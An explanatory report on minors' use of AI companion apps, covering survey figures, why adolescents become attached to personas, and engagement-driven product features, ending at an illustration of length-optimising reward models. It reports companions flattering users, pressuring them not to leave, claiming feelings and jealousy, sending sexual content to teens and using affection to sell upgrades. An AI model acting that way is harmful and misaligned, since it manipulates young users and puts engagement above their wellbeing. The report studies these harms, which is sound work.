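# Minors and AI companion apps: why young users become absorbed, and why age checks and content rules work unevenly

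## What AI companions are and how many minors use them

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company offers, or a person uses, as a friend, partner, confidant or fictional character rather than mainly as a tool for tasks. The user types or speaks freely, and a character with a name, a personality and often a picture replies at any hour, for as long as the user likes. The character is called a persona, and this kind of conversation, which has no fixed script, topic or end, is called open-ended chat.

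Both adults and minors use these services. Regulators and child-safety groups worry about what a persona may write to a minor, such as sexual material or encouragement of self-harm. They also worry that a young user may become attached to the persona and find it hard to pull away. Companies' two main safeguards are age checks and message filters.

Estimates of how many minors use AI companions vary widely. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a survey for the US nonprofit Common Sense Media, found that 72% of American teenagers had used one. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, put the figure at 8% of Australian children aged 10 to 17. The two figures can both be right because the surveys counted different things.

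### How a persona produces a reply

Each persona runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next in the text it receives. The model keeps no record of the user between messages, so each time someone writes to a persona, the company's software has to assemble one long text containing everything the reply should be based on.

The order and details differ between services, but the parts are much the same. A system prompt usually comes first, with standing instructions that the user normally does not see. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* describes these as setting the model's "behaviour, tone, constraints and role". The character description follows, giving the character's name, history, way of speaking, relationship to the user and perhaps a few sample lines of dialogue. The software then adds stored memories,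 which are notes saved from earlier conversations, followed by the most recent messages from both sides. The user's new message comes last.

The model then continues this text. It calculates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, the software picks one of the likelier candidates, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same message can get different replies. The assembled text has a maximum length. In a long relationship, the oldest messages are dropped, and the model no longer receives what they said unless the software has saved it as a memory. This is why a persona's replies may not reflect something the user said weeks earlier.

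Suppose a 15-year-old tells a sarcastic vampire persona that she has failed her maths exam. The software combines her message with the vampire's description, a saved note that she was dreading her father's reaction, and the last few dozen messages. A language model then continues this text, probably with a dry joke from the vampire and a question about whether her father knows yet. Nobody wrote the reply in advance. The saved note and the vampire's description make it seem as if someone has been following her week.

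Filters may act on a user's message or on the companion's reply before the reply appears. For example, Chai told eSafety that in the third quarter of 2025 it sent flagged messages to a different model, which replied that the text was inappropriate.

### Companion apps, user-made characters and assistants

Dedicated companion apps are the easiest to recognise. On Character.AI, the most popular one among teenagers, people talk to fictional figures, celebrities and anime characters. Replika offers a personal "friend" or "partner" whose looks and personality the user can adjust. Nomi lets users keep several companions, write backstories for them and put them in a group chat, according to the slides accompanying Robb and Mann's Common Sense Media survey, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*.

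These apps set different age limits. Character.AI, which had marketed itself to children as young as 13, closed open-ended chat to minors in November 2025. Of the eleven companion apps that Herbert and colleagues named, six, including Chai, Nomi and Replika, were adults-only under their own terms. Of the Australian children, 2% had used one of these adults-only apps.

Users create many personas by writing the character descriptions themselves, and on Character.AI other users can then talk to these characters. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) lists friends, romantic partners, anime figures and animal-like characters among the ready-made and user-made personas. User-made personas complicate supervision because a stranger or another teenager may have written the text that shapes their behaviour. Meta has put AI characters inside Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, so a teenager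 can come across one without installing anything new.

General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini make up the largest and least visible part of the field. Their makers present them as tools for finding information and getting work done, but they too now have memory and personalisation, and users can ask them to role-play or talk to them about their day. Half of the Australian children who had used an assistant had used it for at least one personal purpose. Herbert and colleagues counted health advice, talk about feelings, "hanging out" and role play as personal purposes.

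Users tended to come to confide in ChatGPT gradually. Of those who had discussed personal matters with it, 9% had done so from the first use, 34% after a few uses and 35% only after many. A child who starts using ChatGPT for homework may be confiding in it months later.

Children still use the two kinds of product somewhat differently. Among assistant users, 46% had sought personal advice from an assistant and 28% had used one socially, to chat about interests, role-play or flirt. Among companion users, 28% had sought advice and 43% had socialised, though the companion figures come from only 77 children.

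### What immersion means

Immersion is absorption in a conversation or story with a persona. It may come with attachment to the persona and difficulty stopping, but a young user can experience any of these without the others, and each needs a different remedy.

Absorption means that a story holds the user's attention. A boy may spend three hours playing out a detective plot, then close the app and think no more about it, as he might with a novel or a video game. Attachment means that the user has feelings about one particular character. A girl who spends ten minutes a day with a persona may still tell it her news first, miss it on holiday and grieve if the company alters it. Use is hard to stop when someone keeps returning, or stays on past midnight, after deciding not to. Boredom or habit can cause this even in someone without much affection for any character.

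General surveys measure each of these only indirectly. The nearest measure of absorption is role play, which 12% of American teens reported in Robb and Mann's survey. In the same survey, 9% said they used or saw an AI companion as a friend or best friend, which is closer to attachment.

Feeling understood by AI is another sign of attachment. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 11% of young AI users agreed that AI sometimes seemed to understand them better than most people do. The share was 25% among those who had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, and 3% among those who had not. It was higher among children who found it hard to make friends (22%) than among those who found it easy (8%).

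In the same survey, one in five AI users said that going a month without AI would be somewhat or very hard, and 42% of daily users said the same. But 85% of these children used AI for schoolwork, and many may have been thinking of their homework. The survey's measure of "dependency" has the same weakness, because it combines difficulty with homework, the month without AI and the feeling of being understood. On that measure, 29% of users gave at least one positive answer, but this does not show how many children are immersed in a persona.

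### What the surveys asked and found

Two American surveys give a broader picture of chatbot use than the two behind the 72% and 8% figures: the Common Sense Media census of March 2026 and a Pew Research Center survey reported in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025).

| Survey | Respondents | Dates | What counted | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 US teens, 13–17 | 30 April–14 May 2025 | Companion apps, and assistants used "as companions" | 72% had ever used one; 52% did so at least a few times a month |
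| Faverio and Sidoti | 1,458 US teens, 13–17 | 25 September–9 October 2025 | Any AI chatbot, then six by name | 64% used a chatbot; 9% used Character.AI |
| Herbert and colleagues | 1,950 Australian children, 10–17 | 2 February–4 March 2026 | Named apps, which researchers sorted by how companies market them | 78% had ever used an assistant; 8% a companion |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 US children, 9–17 | 18–26 March 2026 | Any AI, including search summaries | 86% used AI; 67% had used a chatbot |

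In Australia, 79% of children had used an assistant, a companion or both, so nearly every child who had tried a companion had also tried an assistant. More teens (10%) than children aged 10 to 12 (6%) had used a companion. The share was 17% among children with a diagnosed mental health condition and 27% among teens who were not heterosexual or were still working out their sexuality, though that last group included only 96 teens.

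The samples vary in strength. Pew's is the safest to generalise from because it came from a panel that Ipsos recruits mainly by random sampling of home addresses. Robb and Mann combined 719 teens from a panel of that type with 341 from a panel recruited non-randomly, according to EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025). The Australian children all came from a non-randomly recruited panel, with quotas for age, region and other traits.

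Pew and eSafety also reached the children through their parents, and Herbert and colleagues warn that some children may not have mentioned companions because they were embarrassed or wanted to hide them at home. The word "companion" can also put young people off. Spark & Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer* describes testing in which researchers found that "AI companion" carried a stigma and "AI character" worked far better.

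The best-known result on satisfaction is that 31% of teens found conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with real-life friends. This includes 21% who rated them about the same and 10% who rated them higher, while 67% found them less satisfying, most of these much less. Robb and Mann report these as shares of all 1,060 teens, including the 28% who had never used a companion, so the 31% figure reflects guesses as well as experience and is not the share of users who prefer an AI companion to a friend. Among users, 80% spent more time with friends than with AI companions, and 6% spent less. Yet a third of users had at some point taken an important or serious matter to an AI companion instead of a person.

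Later surveys suggest lukewarm enjoyment. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 65% of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17 had used an AI chatbot or companion in their free time. Only 11% of teenage users and 15% of users aged 9 to 12 enjoyed it "a lot". That question covers every kind of chatbot, so the figures may be low partly because few people love homework tools.

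A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries asked more directly about companionship and found that a third had sought it from AI. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that in most countries they most often rated the relationship as middling, though almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated it highly, compared with only 12% of young Poles. Because the sample includes people over 18, the study cannot provide a figure for minors.

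How many users report discomfort depends on the question. A third of companion users (34%) told Robb and Mann that something an AI companion had said or done had made them uncomfortable, including 19% who said this had happened once or twice and 6% who said it happened frequently. Their answers could refer to a sexual advance or just an eerie remark. When Common Sense Media asked chatbot users whether a chatbot had ever said or shown them something that "wasn't okay or wasn't meant for someone your age", 17% said yes.

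Herbert and colleagues asked about specific incidents instead of using general terms, and found that 20% of users of assistants or companions had experienced at least one. Controlling behaviour was the most common type, at 13%. It included chatbots that tried to keep the child talking when the child wanted to stop (8%) and chatbots that suggested only they understood the child (5%). Among teenage users, 7% had received nude or sexual images or had taken part in sexual chat, though the survey did not establish whether they had asked for it. Most children (85%) recalled a positive emotion while using these tools, and 47% recalled a negative one.

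### Why one survey finds 72% and another 8%

Before asking any questions, Robb and Mann showed respondents a definition of AI companions as "like digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". It gave examples of use, such as chatting about the day or one's interests, talking through feelings, and role-playing with fictional characters. It named Character.AI and Replika and added, "It could also include using sites like ChatGPT or Claude as companions", but it excluded homework helpers. The definition therefore depends on how teenagers use an app, and it leaves them to judge whether that use counts. Herbert and colleagues instead had children tick the apps they had used, and decided afterwards which of those were companions.

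The Australian data allow a rough test of how much the definition matters, because the same children also reported what they used the tools for. About 10% of the teens had used a companion app, but just under half had used either an assistant or a companion for a personal purpose. The broader definition gives a figure almost five times as high for the same country, sample and month.

When Pew asked American teens about apps by name, 9% said they used Character.AI, which is close to the Australian result for teens and far below 72%. Character.AI was the only companion app among the six chatbots in that question (Pew Research Center, 2025), so the share of American teens who use any companion app is probably somewhat higher than 9%.

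A few months after 72% of American teens said they had used AI companions, Pew found that only 64% used any AI chatbot, even though companion users should be a subset of chatbot users. The difference in wording may explain part of this, since Pew asked whether teens "ever use" chatbots, while the 72% includes everyone who had tried a companion once. The two panels may also have differed, and some teens may have interpreted the long definition of a companion broadly. The 72% is best taken as an upper estimate of how many American teens had at least tried a personal sort of conversation with an AI. It is weak evidence of how many had a companion in the everyday sense, and 46% of teens in the survey behind the 72% figure regarded AI companions as tools or programs.

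A law or an age check that applies only to companion apps would concern about one teenager in ten. When surveys ask more specifically about turning to a chatbot for comfort or company, the figures range from about 12% to 17%. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12% of teens in the Pew survey had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. Robb and Mann also report 12% for emotional or mental health support. The Australian results, recalculated as shares of all children, are about 17% for talking about feelings or challenges and 13% for hanging out or chatting. Broader wording produces a higher figure. Netsafe (2026), New Zealand's online safety organisation, found that 30% of 1,202 young people had used AI for advice or emotional support.

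Most of this confiding takes place outside companion apps. In the Australian data, roughly 16% of all children had talked about their feelings or challenges with an AI assistant, and about 2% had done so with a companion app. Safeguards that apply only to products sold as companions would not cover most of those conversations.

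## Why adolescents respond to human-like characters

One common explanation of a persona's appeal is that human-like cues, such as a name, a warm tone or the word "I", lead users to treat the chatbot as something with a mind. Because it seems to understand them, they are more inclined to confide in it. Its warm replies make confiding feel worthwhile, and they come back. *Determinants of rural middle school students' adoption of AI chatbots* describes much the same sequence in middle-school pupils, but as an interpretation of its results, since the researchers did not test the whole sequence. The evidence for each step comes from separate studies, many of them with adults.

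### From human-like cues to a returning user

*Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* distinguishes human-likeness, which designers build into a product, from anthropomorphism, which is the user's attribution of human feelings, thoughts or intentions to it. Two teenagers can read the same question from a sarcastic vampire persona, and one can see a friend who remembers her week while the other sees a clever program.

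Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, cite older research in which people applied ordinary social rules to computers while knowing that no human was involved. Out of habits formed with people, a user may thank a chatbot or feel rude for leaving mid-conversation without having thought about why.

Children, at least, are more eager to befriend a machine if they think it has a mind. In *The Minds That Matter*, researchers presented children with robots that had one of several kinds of mental capacity, or none. Children of all ages in the study wanted to be friends with the robots that had any of these capacities much more than with the robot that had none, by roughly one standard deviation.

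Confiding seems to depend on attributing some mental abilities to the listener but not others. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, children judged a chatbot to be about as able as a human to think and decide, but less able to experience things. Such a listener seems able to follow a problem and unlikely to take offence at it.

Namvarpour and colleagues analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about relationships with chatbots that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. Some posters said they could talk openly because nobody in the conversation could judge them. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of research on young people and AI, similarly reports that children told chatbots about secrets or sadness that they would not tell their parents. The Reddit posts cannot show how common this is, because people who post in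 such forums are probably more involved with chatbots than most users, and nobody confirmed their ages.

The companion's replies then reward the user. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews experiments in which talking with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking with a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube or writing a journal. Feeling heard explained the relief better than the chatbot's conversational skill did. Over a week, each day's use brought relief again, but the relief did not build up, which would give a user a reason to return the next day. In a different study, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. Part of a chatbot's advantage may be that it is available late at night.

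De Freitas interprets users' return to AI companions as attachment, as defined in attachment theory. The theory, which began as an account of infants and their carers, holds that people under stress seek out a figure who makes them feel safe. They stay close to that figure, suffer when they are apart, turn to it for comfort and draw confidence from it to do other things. De Freitas finds signs of all four behaviours in users of AI companions, though the evidence for the last is the weakest. Much of the evidence comes from users of Replika, an app for adults.

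Repeated use may also make a chatbot seem more like it has a mind. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) cites a four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues in which more relational replies made adults more attached to a chatbot and more inclined to see it as a companion and as conscious. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* found a weaker effect in a shorter test, in which 52 participants chatted with an AI as if with a friend for several days. They rated the AI slightly more lifelike than they did after a period of journaling (3.28 against 3.00 out of 5), but not significantly more human-like.

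### When people see a mind in a machine

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed a widely cited theory of when people anthropomorphise. It has three factors, one about knowledge and two about motives.

The first is *elicited agent knowledge*. People make sense of an unfamiliar thing using the knowledge that comes to mind most easily, and they know a great deal about being human. *Anthropomorphizing Technology* divides this knowledge into what people know from their own experience and what they have learned about others. The more a thing resembles a person, the more readily this knowledge comes to mind and the better it seems to fit. A persona may have no body or moving face, but it converses fluently and personally, which only people did until recently.

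*Effectance motivation* is the wish to understand and predict what other agents will do. People are more likely to attribute intentions to something when they care what it will do next but are unsure. A persona's replies are partly random, so a user who gets a cool answer on Monday and an affectionate one on Tuesday may conclude that the persona was in a bad mood on Monday.

*Sociality motivation* is the desire for contact and affection. Epley and colleagues predict that people who don't feel connected to other people will be quicker to attribute a mind to something that isn't human.

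All three factors can apply at any age, so on this account an adolescent would anthropomorphise a chatbot more than an adult only by having less other knowledge to draw on, a stronger need to predict the chatbot or a stronger wish for company. A lack of other knowledge fits young children best. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025), 23 children, only two of whom had used an AI chatbot before, rated a chatbot's mental abilities below a parent's but still gave it more than 4 out of 5 on average for both perception and knowledge. Most teenagers have used chatbots, and many regard AI companions as tools or programs, so the wish for company is the more plausible explanation for them.

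### Seeking online what is missing offline

Psychologists use the term *social compensation* for the idea that people go online to find what they lack offline. A boy with few friends at school might talk to a persona because it is the easiest company to get. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* discusses this idea alongside two others. *Social enhancement* is the idea that people who already have plenty of support also gain the most from online contact. *Displacement* is the idea that time online replaces and weakens contact with people.

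If young people use chatbots to compensate for isolation, the most isolated should be the keenest users. But if chatbot use displaces contact with other people, heavy users would become isolated, which would produce the same pattern. A simple correlation between loneliness and chatbot use is therefore not enough to distinguish compensation from displacement.

*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* explains that loneliness in this research means a gap between the connection people want and the connection they have. The number of friends a teenager has therefore doesn't determine whether they are lonely.

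Some surveys find a link between loneliness and social use of chatbots. *Teens, Tech, and Talk* (Vanhoffelen, Vandenbosch and Schreurs, 2025) cites a study of Danish high-school students in which those who had socially supportive conversations with chatbots were lonelier, and felt less supported by other people, than students who did not use chatbots. Similarly, in the Common Sense Media census, feeling understood by AI was more common among children who struggled to make friends.

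One study that followed adolescents over time gives some evidence that distress comes before dependence on AI. Vanhoffelen and colleagues report that mental health problems predicted a stronger wish for company and escape, and that these motives in turn predicted dependence.

The purpose of use seems to matter more than the amount. Greenwood and Shang (2026), in *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, surveyed 361 American adults who used chatbots and found no link between loneliness and how often they used them. Lonelier people did not find chatbots more comforting. They did find them easier to deal with than humans, but the correlation was only 0.11. It appeared among people aged 18 to 24 but not among those aged 48 to 54, though the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Loneliness may make a chatbot seem like a low-risk alternative to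 talking to someone without leading to heavy use.

### Absorption in stories

Some young users want a story more than someone to listen to them. Readers and film-goers routinely lose track of time, worry about characters they know are fictional and miss them afterwards. In role play with a persona, unlike in a novel, the user writes half of the scene and the character responds. A boy playing a detective decides whom to question, and the suspect's answers depend on what he asks.

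Psychologists call one-sided bonds with celebrities and other media figures *parasocial relationships*. Namvarpour and colleagues describe a dispute over whether the term fits AI companions. Some researchers apply it because a companion has no experiences of its own, so the intimacy exists only on the user's side. Others find it too narrow because a companion, unlike a singer with fans, draws on earlier exchanges, can change the course of the conversation and responds to the individual user, as when a Character.AI user gets a personal message after a bad day.

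Fiction can also make it easier to disclose something painful. In the Reddit posts, one user found it easier to convey panic through a role-play scene than to explain it directly, and another used invented scenarios to get some distance from painful experiences. Others tried out different pronouns, or practised romantic conversations before telling a crush how they felt. These uses suit adolescents, who are working out who they are and how relationships work, and they have counterparts in diaries, drama clubs and fan fiction.

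In a few accounts, the role-play affected users' everyday lives. One user sometimes could not tell whether a remembered event had happened offline or in a chat. Others noticed their personalities becoming more like the characters they played, in one case to an uncomfortable degree. Namvarpour and colleagues call this change "identity bleed". They paraphrased the posts to protect the writers, so the original wording is not available. A handful of accounts from people who chose to post cannot show how often this happens.

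### An experiment with two transcripts

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, tested whether a chatbot's manner changes how adolescents feel about it. They recruited 284 pairs of American parents and children aged 11 to 15 (average 13) through an online research platform. Each child and each parent read two chats, in random order, between a chatbot and a pupil whose group had ignored their ideas for a school project. The researchers generated both chats with a language model and kept them almost equal in length (175 and 179 words).

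In the relational version, the chatbot spoke in the first person, sympathised and promised support. It told the pupil, "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." In the transparent version, the chatbot was supportive but more informational, and made clear that it was not human, saying, "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting". In both chats, the chatbot encouraged the pupil to speak to the group again, and the pupil decided to try.

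The children rated each chatbot on five-point scales straight after reading the chat.

| Adolescents' average rating (1–5) | Relational | Transparent | Statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeability | 4.38 | 3.77 | Yes |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | Yes |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | Yes |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | Yes |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | No |

Style had its clearest effect on emotional closeness, where it accounted for about 25% of the variation that other factors in the statistical models left unexplained, compared with 4% or less on every other scale.

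Kim and colleagues conclude that the children found the two styles similarly helpful, and that a more transparent chatbot could therefore stay useful while seeming less human. The ratings only weakly support this. The helpfulness gap (0.41 points) was wider than the trust gap (0.31), which did reach statistical significance, so helpfulness may well have differed too.

After reading both chats, 66.8% of the adolescents preferred the relational chatbot, 13.8% preferred the transparent one and 19.4% liked both equally. Parents, who were choosing with their child in mind, were more cautious. Among them, 28.8% preferred the transparent chatbot and 53.4% preferred the relational one, especially when they imagined a child who felt lonely or feared the judgement of peers. These percentages exclude people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot, including 27 adolescents who wanted neither. With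 those people included, about 60% of adolescents and half of parents chose the relational chatbot.

The adolescents who chose the human-like style differed roughly as social compensation would predict. Their parents rated family relationships lower, at an average of 46.6 against 51.9 for those who chose the transparent style. The adolescents themselves reported more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9) and more stress (55.8 against 51.6). Their peer relationships were poorer than those of adolescents who liked both chatbots equally, but not significantly poorer than those of adolescents who preferred the transparent one. Parent-reported depressive symptoms did not differ significantly between the groups, and the evidence on social isolation was borderline.

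On these scales, the reference population averages 50 and a standard deviation is ten points. The adolescents who preferred the relational style were therefore close to average in anxiety, while the 35 or so who preferred the transparent style were less anxious than most. Most adolescents in this sample liked the affectionate chatbot, so the preference was not confined to a troubled minority, although it was more common among those with more anxiety and weaker family ties. Girls reported more stress, anxiety and isolation than boys, but boys rated the relational chatbot higher than girls did on all five rating scales.

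Participants only read someone else's conversation, so their ratings reflect a first impression rather than a relationship. The transcripts also differed in more than the chatbot's style. The pupil thanks the chatbot only in the relational transcript, which may have suggested to readers that the chatbot had helped. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences, such as perceived warmth, may have affected the results.

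The sample was also unusual because 58% of the adolescents had used a companion app, several times the share in eSafety's Australian survey. The researchers surveyed each family only once, so they cannot tell whether anxious children are drawn to warm chatbots or whether using them adds to children's anxiety.

### Minors compared with adults

Minors may be more susceptible than adults to human-like characters because they are still developing. Adolescents care a great deal about peer acceptance, respond strongly to social reward and are still gaining self-control. De Freitas writes that their social sensitivity "outpaces their impulse control". A persona that always answers kindly would therefore be especially attractive to them and especially hard to stop talking to. Vanhoffelen and colleagues add that younger adolescents tend to know less about digital media and are still learning to reason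 about other minds, which may make it harder for them to keep in mind that a chatbot is not a person.

Each of these points is plausible, but De Freitas asserts the mismatch between sensitivity and self-control without testing it on chatbot users. Developmental psychologists also disagree about how general the mismatch is. Older adolescents can reason much as adults do when calm, and do worse mainly when emotions run high or friends are watching. The mismatch may therefore matter more in a 1 a.m. chat about a break-up than in a chat about homework. Sensitivity to peers could even make a persona less appealing, because it cannot include a teenager in a social group and may embarrass one whose friends find out.

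Direct comparisons by age give mixed results. In 2023, Vanhoffelen and colleagues surveyed 303 Belgian secondary-school pupils, with an average age of 16, about My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat. About 70% had used it. Younger pupils were more likely to have used it and reported more positive feelings afterwards. Both differences were small, and the positive feelings were infrequent, averaging 2.0 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). Younger adolescents also tend to report more positive emotions in general, so the chatbot may not explain the difference in feelings.

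Two other studies found no such trend. Among the 11- to 15-year-olds in Kim and colleagues' study, age made no difference to how human-like either chatbot seemed. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, age also did not affect how much of a mind children saw in the chatbot.

The youngest adults can be the least impressed by AI systems. In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) had 1,485 Americans send prewritten questions about cooking, travel, careers, health and medication to a simulated AI system. Some participants only read the answers, while others also heard a voice. The system introduced its answers with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

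People aged 18 to 26 trusted the system less than average and rated its human-likeness about one point below the overall average, on a scale that went up to 25. The voice made the system seem slightly more human, but there was no sign that it affected young people more. The word "I" made no difference. If the same is true of adolescents, the sympathy and promises in Kim and colleagues' relational transcript probably mattered more than its use of the first person.

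Greenwood and Shang's results appear to suggest the opposite. Participants aged 18 to 24 found chatbots more comforting than those aged 48 to 54 did (3.50 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale), although both averages were below the midpoint. The two studies are compatible if people can take comfort from a chatbot without thinking it very human. The studies also covered different things, since nobody in Cohn and colleagues' experiment discussed a personal problem.

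Neither of these studies included anyone under 18, and none of the studies described here compared how attached minors and adults became after the same live conversations. Kim and colleagues came closest because they also had the parents rate both chatbots, but they analysed only the adolescents' ratings.

The evidence directly shows that many adolescents like relational language and feel closer to a chatbot that uses it. The claim that they are more susceptible than adults is still largely inferred from how adolescents develop. Adults become attached too. In one study that De Freitas describes, Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone in their lives except a close family member. Even if minors are no more susceptible than adults, there is a case for protecting them more strictly, because a 13-year-old has less experience of relationships to compare a persona with and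 depends more on adults for help if something goes wrong.

A common reply to worries about young users is that imaginative play with characters is normal. Airenti, Cruciani and Plebe note in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Anthropomorphism* that children often talk to dolls and figures as if they were alive, and that adults attribute feelings to animals. A teenager who plays out a romance with a vampire may know that the character isn't real, just as a child who comforts a teddy bear knows it is a toy.

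People can become attached to things they know are artificial, so young users need not be deluded for this to happen. One of the Reddit users knew the chatbot was not real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. The comparison with toys is also limited, because a child supplies both sides of a conversation with a teddy bear, whereas a company's software writes the character's side and may use it to prolong the chat.

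In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) argue that users can know an AI is engineered and still engage with it as a human-like companion. They had 22 adults chat for a month with a companion called Day, which followed conversational goals that the participants did not know about. One participant said it had "a mind of its own". When the researchers revealed Day's instructions and goals, some participants felt empowered and others disenchanted.

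Many teenagers may therefore learn nothing new from a notice that the persona is only a program. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants felt less close to the chatbot when its whole manner was different, and a notice above an otherwise affectionate chat may reduce closeness much less.

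## Product features that keep the conversation going

Many AI companion companies earn more when users stay longer, because their income comes from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising. Their products include features that encourage long and frequent chats, such as the speed of the replies and the way a persona responds to a goodbye.

Two studies describe these features in detail. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people about romantic relationships they had with chatbots between the ages of 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chat histories. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, opened accounts on Replika, Nomi, Linky, Paradot and HiWaifu and recorded what a new user encountered in late 2025, before and after paying. Neither study included minors, so they are better evidence of what the features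 are than of how teenagers react to them.

### Speed, questions, memory and agreement

When the companion app Chai added one second to its chatbot's response time, conversations became 3% shorter, and adding two seconds made them 6% shorter (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*). A teenager might put the phone down while waiting for a friend who is asleep or takes an hour to answer a text, but a companion app leaves no such gap.

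Companions also tend to end their replies with a question. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study told his companion that he felt down, and then that her words had helped. The chat could have ended there, but the companion asked him to describe how he felt now and added, "I've got all the time for you." Someone used to human conversation may find it rude to leave a question like that unanswered. But in Yun and colleagues' month-long test of the companion Day, persistent questions about feelings sometimes made participants feel pushed.

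Memory makes the replies personal. A woman told Chen and Hiniker that her companion would bring up a small detail she had mentioned days before, which made her feel he genuinely cared. The detail probably came from a saved note, but when a person remembers such a thing, it is a sign of attention. Memory also makes it harder to switch apps, since a new one has no record of the user's life. Namvarpour and colleagues conclude from the Reddit posts they studied that instant replies, retained context and adjustable personas matter most in combination. Some posters were distressed when a companion's memory changed.

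Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user *sycophancy*. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that backing away was "actually a very smart thing to do", and she began to trust it more and ask for its judgement more often. Another participant talked to her companion about problems with her boyfriend because she could count on it to take her side. Users typically underestimate this bias, according to *Technological folie à deux* (2025), so they may treat the agreement as an independent opinion.

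### Claimed feelings, voices and faces

Rauh and colleagues recorded 171 examples of human-like presentation in the five apps. The largest group, 61 examples, implied that the character had inner states such as emotions or hunger. Characters expressed a bond with the user early, often in the first conversation.

A companion that claims to have feelings gives the user someone to look after. De Freitas argues that AI companions differ from most other objects of attachment because they evoke the urge to give care as well as the wish to receive it. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants told his companion he was tired of studying, it replied that it was worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was wrong. Another participant's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, however often she said yes. Such users may stay because the companion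 seems to need them, even when they have had enough company.

A voice or a moving face makes it feel more like someone is there. OpenAI has acknowledged that its chatbot's human-like voice could promote emotional attachment in some users, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). One of Chen and Hiniker's participants wanted to leave the app Kindroid but went back, partly because the characters waved and moved their mouths as they talked. A voice made little difference in Cohn and colleagues' experiment with prewritten questions, so it may matter more once a user cares about the character.

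### Notifications, rewards and paid intimacy

Companion apps can send notifications in the character's name. One woman visiting her boyfriend's city received messages from her Character.AI companion asking why she was with someone else and adding, "I could be better." A journalist who tested a chatbot based on Jacob Black from *Twilight* told KQED that it messaged her several times after she had stopped replying. Such messages reach people after they have left the conversation, and ignoring them can feel like ignoring a person.

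Some apps also reward users for returning. In Rauh and colleagues' audit, Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users virtual currency for their first visit each day, and Linky and Paradot also gave it for turning on notifications. All three ranked the user's relationship with a character in levels, like those in a video game, and higher levels unlocked features such as greater "intimacy". Users who stay away miss the daily reward and progress more slowly.

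Some companion apps also use a character's affection to sell things. Paradot notified users that a character was forming memories of them, then asked for an upgrade when they tried to read those memories. In Replika, the companion's avatar stood in the background of the subscription page and responded warmly when the user bought things for it. One autistic participant in Chen and Hiniker's study thought $40 was well spent on a companion that described having the same family troubles as the participant. A teenager without a bank card can still earn some virtual currency by coming back every day.

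Designers call an interface that steers users against their own interests a *dark pattern*, but it is not always clear which features qualify. Rauh and colleagues' annotators disagreed about whether the term covers rewards for inviting friends and features locked behind levels, both of which are common in mobile games. Unlike those games, a companion app may lock a character the user loves.

### How training can favour longer conversations

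A company can end up with a clingy companion without anyone writing a clingy character. After a language model has learned to hold a conversation, developers often train it further on signs of what users like, such as star ratings, whether they wrote back or whether they returned the next day. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict one of these signs. If *c* is the conversation so far and *r* is a possible reply, a reward model for conversation length calculates

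R(c, r) = the probability that the user keeps chatting after receiving r.

Developers can have the chatbot draft several replies and send the one with the highest score R, or they can use reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot so that its replies have the highest possible average R. R does not measure whether a reply did the user any good.

Suppose the 15-year-old who failed her maths exam tells her vampire persona at half past midnight that she should sleep before the resit. The software chooses between two draft replies. The scores are invented, and H is a rating of each reply's helpfulness from 0 to 1.

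| Draft reply | R | H |
|---|---|---|
| Bedtime: "Go to sleep. Algebra is immortal too, it can wait." | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Cliffhanger: "Then you'll never learn who was in the crypt." | 0.7 | 0.3 |

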